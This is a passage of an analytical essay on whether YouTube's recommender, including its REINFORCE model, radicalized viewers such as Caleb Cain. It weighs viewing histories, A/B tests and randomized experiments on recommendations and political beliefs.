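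YouTube has also rebuilt much of its recommender since 2023, and the changes include the language-model generator it described in 2025. Recent research has partly shifted to other questions. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* covers both what channels produce and what people watch, and *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tests whether recommendations change political attitudes. Neither measures how often YouTube's current recommender leads people to extreme videos, on Shorts or elsewhere.

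### Was it REINFORCE?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the REINFORCE model. Researchers outside YouTube see only the finished page, which doesn't show which generator nominated each video. Haroon and colleagues say they didn't try to separate the algorithm's different workings.

The timing of changes in far-right viewing is also weak evidence of whether REINFORCE influenced it. The Nielsen data cover the years before and after YouTube began to use REINFORCE, in about 2018, but the supply of political videos, the news and the rest of the recommender were all changing in those years, and YouTube began to demote borderline content soon after. The number of far-right viewers peaked at the end of 2016, before REINFORCE could have affected them.

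Google's A/B tests of the REINFORCE model come closer to answering this question. In one test, the model nominated less common videos more often, but the paper doesn't break them down by subject, so they could have been about fringe politics or anything else. To measure the model's effect on extreme viewing, YouTube would need to turn it off for a random group of users and compare how many extreme videos they and other users were shown and watched, but it has not published such a test.

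## Do recommendations change political beliefs?

In late 2014 YouTube recommended a self-help video to Caleb Cain, a college dropout in West Virginia who was broke and depressed. The video was by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk-show host who mixed advice on dating and job interviews with attacks on feminism. Cain was a liberal and often disagreed with him, but he kept watching. Over the next two years he found many other right-wing creators and adopted much of their politics. According to a June 2019 profile in The New York Times, his transformation was complete by the night of the 2016 election. He then began watching openly white-nationalist channels, though he says he never accepted Holocaust denial or the idea of a white ethnostate.

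In 2018 left-wing videos began to appear in his recommendations. He watched a debate about immigration to cheer on Lauren Southern, a far-right activist, and reluctantly decided that her opponent, the liberal YouTuber Steven Bonnell, had won. He also found ContraPoints, the channel of Natalie Wynn, a former academic philosopher. At first he dismissed her videos as propaganda, but eventually they persuaded him. By 2019 he had left the far right and started a left-wing channel of his own.

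### What his viewing history shows

Cain gave the newspaper his YouTube history of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches, which is good evidence of what he watched and when. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as in 2015, and far-right channels made up most of his viewing.

The history begins in 2015, so it doesn't cover the initial Molyneux recommendation. It lists only videos and searches, so it doesn't show what else YouTube offered him or whether he reached a video through a recommendation, a subscription or a link. He watched nearly five videos for every search, which is consistent with following recommendations but also with working through a favourite channel.

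The jump in 2016 has a simpler explanation than the recommender. Cain had taken a job packing boxes in a furniture warehouse, where he could play videos all day. Some of his favourite creators were also moving to the right. Molyneux began to host white nationalists, so even a viewer who ignored recommendations and watched only his channel would have seen more extreme videos over time.

### Could REINFORCE have played a part?

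The dates make it very unlikely that REINFORCE helped to radicalize Cain. A reader of the profile could easily conclude that it did, because the profile describes REINFORCE just before it returns to election night in 2016.

| Date | Cain | YouTube's recommender |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | | Watch time becomes the leading signal |
| Late 2014 | Gets the Molyneux recommendation | Still favours watch time |
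| 2015 | His surviving history begins | Google Brain starts to rebuild it with neural networks |
| November 2016 | Has turned to the far right | Neural networks predict watch time |
| 2018 | Finds left-wing videos | Probably includes REINFORCE |
| February 2019 | | Minmin Chen describes the REINFORCE launch in a talk |

Chen and colleagues don't give a launch date, but Chen said the system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years. Taken literally, that means it launched after February 2017. Engineers may have run small tests earlier, but neither the paper nor the profile mentions any from before the election.

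The watch-time system, by contrast, had been running for more than two years when Cain got the Molyneux recommendation, so it could have influenced what he saw throughout his turn to the right. His viewing history can't show how much difference it made, because nobody knows what he would have watched under another system.

If REINFORCE affected Cain at all, it was probably in 2018, when it may have helped left-wing videos reach him. But a simpler recommender could have done the same. Wynn, Bonnell and similar creators covered the same topics as the far right and sometimes replied directly to its videos, which led YouTube to recommend their videos to the same audience.

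### Watching a video and believing it

People may watch a far-right video because they already agree with it, find it entertaining or want to argue with it. Some are less convinced afterward, as Cain was when he watched Southern debate.

Commentators on both sides often skip the step from what people watch to what they believe. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, treats the experiment with counterfactual bots as further evidence against the idea that algorithms are behind America's political dysfunction. But that experiment measured what bots and people watched, so it doesn't show whether recommendations change people's beliefs.

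Converts' own accounts are more direct evidence. Bellingcat, an investigative news site, analyzed messages from far-right chat rooms and found that members named YouTube more often than anything else as the cause of their conversion, according to The New York Times. But the messages leave out people who watched the same videos and weren't persuaded. They also don't show whether the recommender was responsible, since a member who credits YouTube may have watched a video that a friend sent him.

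To find out whether a recommender changes beliefs, researchers need to randomly assign people to different recommenders and then compare their beliefs. Assigning the videos themselves instead measures the effect of having to watch them, including on people who would normally have clicked on something else.

### An experiment with altered recommendations

Naijia Liu and eleven colleagues ran such an experiment for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in February 2025. (She is not the Liu who tested the "Not interested" button.) The team built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

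Each participant watched up to five videos, starting with an assigned one and choosing each later video from four recommendations. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video before they could skip to the end. The recommendations came from YouTube's own network of suggestions, but the researchers changed the mix. In the balanced version, two of the four videos took the same side as the one just watched and two took the other side. In the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the other.

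Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again right after it. The researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and used the first survey to divide people into liberals, moderates and conservatives. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

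| Study | Started | Topic | Source of participants | Recruited | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2021 | Gun control | Mechanical Turk | 2,583 | 1,650 |
| 2 | April 2022 | Minimum wage | Mechanical Turk | 2,442 | 1,679 |
| 3 | April 2022 | Minimum wage | YouGov | 2,826 | 2,715 |

Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and YouGov is a polling company. The researchers excluded people who took part more than once or didn't engage with the site.

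**Effects on viewing**

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points.

People who clicked at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. The shift is smaller than a three-to-one split might suggest because the slant depended on the most recent video, so someone who chose a video from the other side then got mostly videos from that side. For random clickers, the chance of choosing a video on the same side as the first one falls from 75% at the first choice to 62.5%, 56% and 53% at the next three. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced version.

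A shift of 6 to 12 points over four choices means people watched between a quarter and half a video more from their own side. The experiment therefore tested whether a fairly small change in viewing affects beliefs. Its results are weaker evidence about someone like Cain, who watched mostly far-right videos for years.

The recommendations also affected how long some moderates' sessions lasted. In Study 3, slanted recommendations after a liberal first video lengthened sessions by 7.3 minutes. In Study 1, slanted recommendations after a conservative first video shortened them by 4.9 minutes. Both differences are large relative to the average session of 23 minutes.

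**Effects on beliefs**

Each of the three studies compared slanted with balanced recommendations in four groups: liberals, conservatives, moderates who started with a liberal video, and moderates who started with a conservative one. In 10 of these 12 comparisons, the slant had no significant effect on people's views of the issue. Both exceptions were in Study 3, where conservatives became 0.03 more conservative on the index and moderates who started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. The slant had no significant effect on trust in the media or hostility towards the other party.

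In their abstract, the researchers report "no detectable polarizing effects", which is slightly too strong given the two exceptions. Both are in the direction critics of YouTube would predict, and both come from the study with the most usable participants. But Study 2 used the same design on the same topic and found neither effect, so I wouldn't treat them as established.

The studies could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Most of the survey questions had five possible answers, so moving one step on every question changes a person's index by 0.25. The average would shift by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one step on every question and everyone else gave the same answers as before. Effects much larger than that are unlikely in the groups where the researchers detected no shift.

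The studies did detect some persuasion. When slanted recommendations followed, moderates whose first video was conservative ended up slightly more conservative than those whose first video was liberal. In each study, some estimates of this effect were two or three times the smallest effect of the recommender that the study could reliably detect. With balanced recommendations, the first video made no discernible difference. The recommender might therefore affect whether a first impression lasts, but a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

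**Increasingly extreme videos**

The first three studies didn't test escalation, because YouTube's recommendations for these videos didn't become more extreme. In May 2024 the researchers started a fourth study, in which 1,032 people from Mechanical Turk watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became steadily more extreme and others stayed at the same level. Participants couldn't choose their videos, much as when YouTube plays the next one automatically.

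Escalation had no detectable effect on participants' views, though moderates again moved modestly towards the side they were shown. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something. People can evidently learn about an issue without changing their position on it, at least on the same day.

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) discloses that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was among the funders of the first three studies. Meta has an interest in research that clears recommenders of blame, but the grant was unrestricted, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The 2023 paper is an early version whose title makes a general claim about recommendations, which the published title limits to short-term exposure.

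### What half an hour can't show

Critics can object that 23 minutes is too short a time to turn anyone into an extremist. The researchers reply that most persuasion experiments are much shorter. They reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal that published their study and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. In one experiment they cite, videos averaging 52 seconds shifted people's views on policy.

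So half an hour is long enough to change minds a little. What happens over months depends mostly on how quickly each change fades. Suppose that one session shifts a viewer by 0.005, too little for these studies to detect. If nothing fades, 40 such sessions add up to 0.2, which is nearly one step on every question. If half of the accumulated shift disappears between sessions, the total never rises above

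$$\frac{0.005}{1-0.5} = 0.01$$

The experiment can't distinguish these two cases, because it ended with a single survey on the day of viewing. Andrew Guess, who co-led the research, told Pavlak (2025) in *Research Record* that estimating the longer-term effect might require assumptions about how persuasion decays.

Longer experiments have had mixed results. The published paper by Naijia Liu's team describes one that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users and nudged their recommendations towards balanced news. The users watched more of this news, but their attitudes didn't detectably change.

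A field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found that its algorithmic feed can influence some political attitudes. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the feed promoted engaging political posts, which in this case were more conservative, and people then changed which accounts they followed. They kept seeing such posts as a result. A single session on an artificial website can't reveal such an effect, because nothing carries over to the next day. On YouTube, a viewer might similarly subscribe to a channel after one recommendation and watch it for years.

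Another experiment on X changed how much hostile and antidemocratic content people saw during the 2024 US election campaign. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert concludes that such content increases people's dislike of their political opponents, whereas changing only the ideological mix often does little. The YouTube experiments changed the ideological mix, so they may not have tested the kind of content that matters most. But the X experiment also measured effects over a short period, and X's users scroll through posts instead of choosing videos.

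### Paid participants and safe topics

People paid to watch political videos may be less attentive than people who chose to watch them, and they know that a survey is coming. The paper's main text doesn't address this objection directly, but some of its results suggest that participants behaved somewhat like ordinary viewers. They stayed longer or left sooner depending on what they were offered, and they picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by chance.

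Cain's situation was different from theirs. He was lonely and looking for help, and Molyneux gave him personal advice before converting him to a political cause. A set of videos about the minimum wage doesn't offer that kind of help.

The researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism because it would have been unethical to risk persuading people of either. They chose gun control, on which views are strongly partisan and hard to change, and the minimum wage, on which views should be easier to change. They accept that people might be more persuadable on less familiar issues. A viewer who has long heard arguments about gun control may have no reply ready when he first hears a claim about race and IQ.

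### One viewer in a thousand

Like average watch time, the average shift in beliefs can be small even when a few people are strongly affected. If slanted recommendations moved one viewer in a thousand from the middle of the index to the conservative end, a shift of 0.5, and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.0005. That is a fortieth of the smallest effect that any of the first three studies could reliably detect.

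Detecting this average would take about 1,600 times as many people, by the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes. If one person in a thousand were susceptible, Study 3 would have had two or three such people among its 2,715 usable participants. YouTube has more than 2.1 billion logged-in users a month, so the same rate would mean over two million susceptible users.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group. They found no sign that the effects varied with age, political interest, YouTube use or a college education, but susceptibility may depend on things they didn't analyse, such as loneliness or a recent failure. They also had trouble recruiting enough people for such long sessions, and warn that controlled experiments may never detect effects much smaller than the ones they looked for.

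YouTube could study rare cases more easily. It already adds some randomness to its recommendations, so it could find similar viewers who, by chance, did or didn't get a recommendation for a particular channel, and survey them a year later. The survey would have to measure individual changes, not only averages, and cover more than two dates. If researchers had interviewed Cain only in 2014 and 2019, they would have recorded him as a liberal and then a left-winger, and missed his years on the far right.

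### Supply and demand

Munger and his co-author Joe Phillips think the argument about YouTube's politics focuses too much on the recommender. They explain right-wing YouTube by the supply of videos and the demand for them. YouTube let far more people produce political video, and many viewers, such as truck drivers, office workers with headphones and Cain in his warehouse, had hours each day when they could listen but not read.

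Munger estimates that from about 2013 to 2017, English-language YouTube had plenty of far-right videos in the style that young, internet-minded viewers liked, and almost no left-wing ones. A recommender that correctly predicted Cain's interest in politics and his taste for that style would have had few other videos to recommend to him.

Munger asks how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent Cain's radicalization. Molyneux was already popular, so Cain might well have come across him anyway. After the first video, he could have watched the rest of Molyneux's channel in order of popularity. Munger guesses that the outcome would have been much the same.

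This account leads to different predictions from one that mostly blames the recommender. If Munger and Phillips are right, changing the recommendations while keeping the same videos available should have little effect on viewers' politics, but the arrival of appealing creators with other views should have a large one. The experiments by Naijia Liu's team fit the first prediction, though only for small changes in viewing. Cain's story fits the second, because he changed his mind after left-wing creators learned to make videos he enjoyed.

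But YouTube recommended those videos to him, so his story doesn't show that the recommender was unimportant. YouTube also reported that viewing fell after it demoted borderline videos, which suggests that the recommender affects what people watch even when the supply of videos stays the same, whether or not it changes their beliefs.

The supply of videos also depends partly on the recommender. A month after the switch to watch time, YouTube let all creators earn money from advertising, which gave far-right creators a reason to make more of the long videos that the new system favoured. If YouTube had promoted something else, other creators might have prospered, and Cain would have had a different set of videos to choose from. The experiments couldn't measure this effect because they used videos that already existed.

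Munger limits his argument to YouTube as it was around 2016. He considers the algorithm much more important on TikTok, where a continuous feed quickly shows creators what viewers want. The same may be true of YouTube Shorts.
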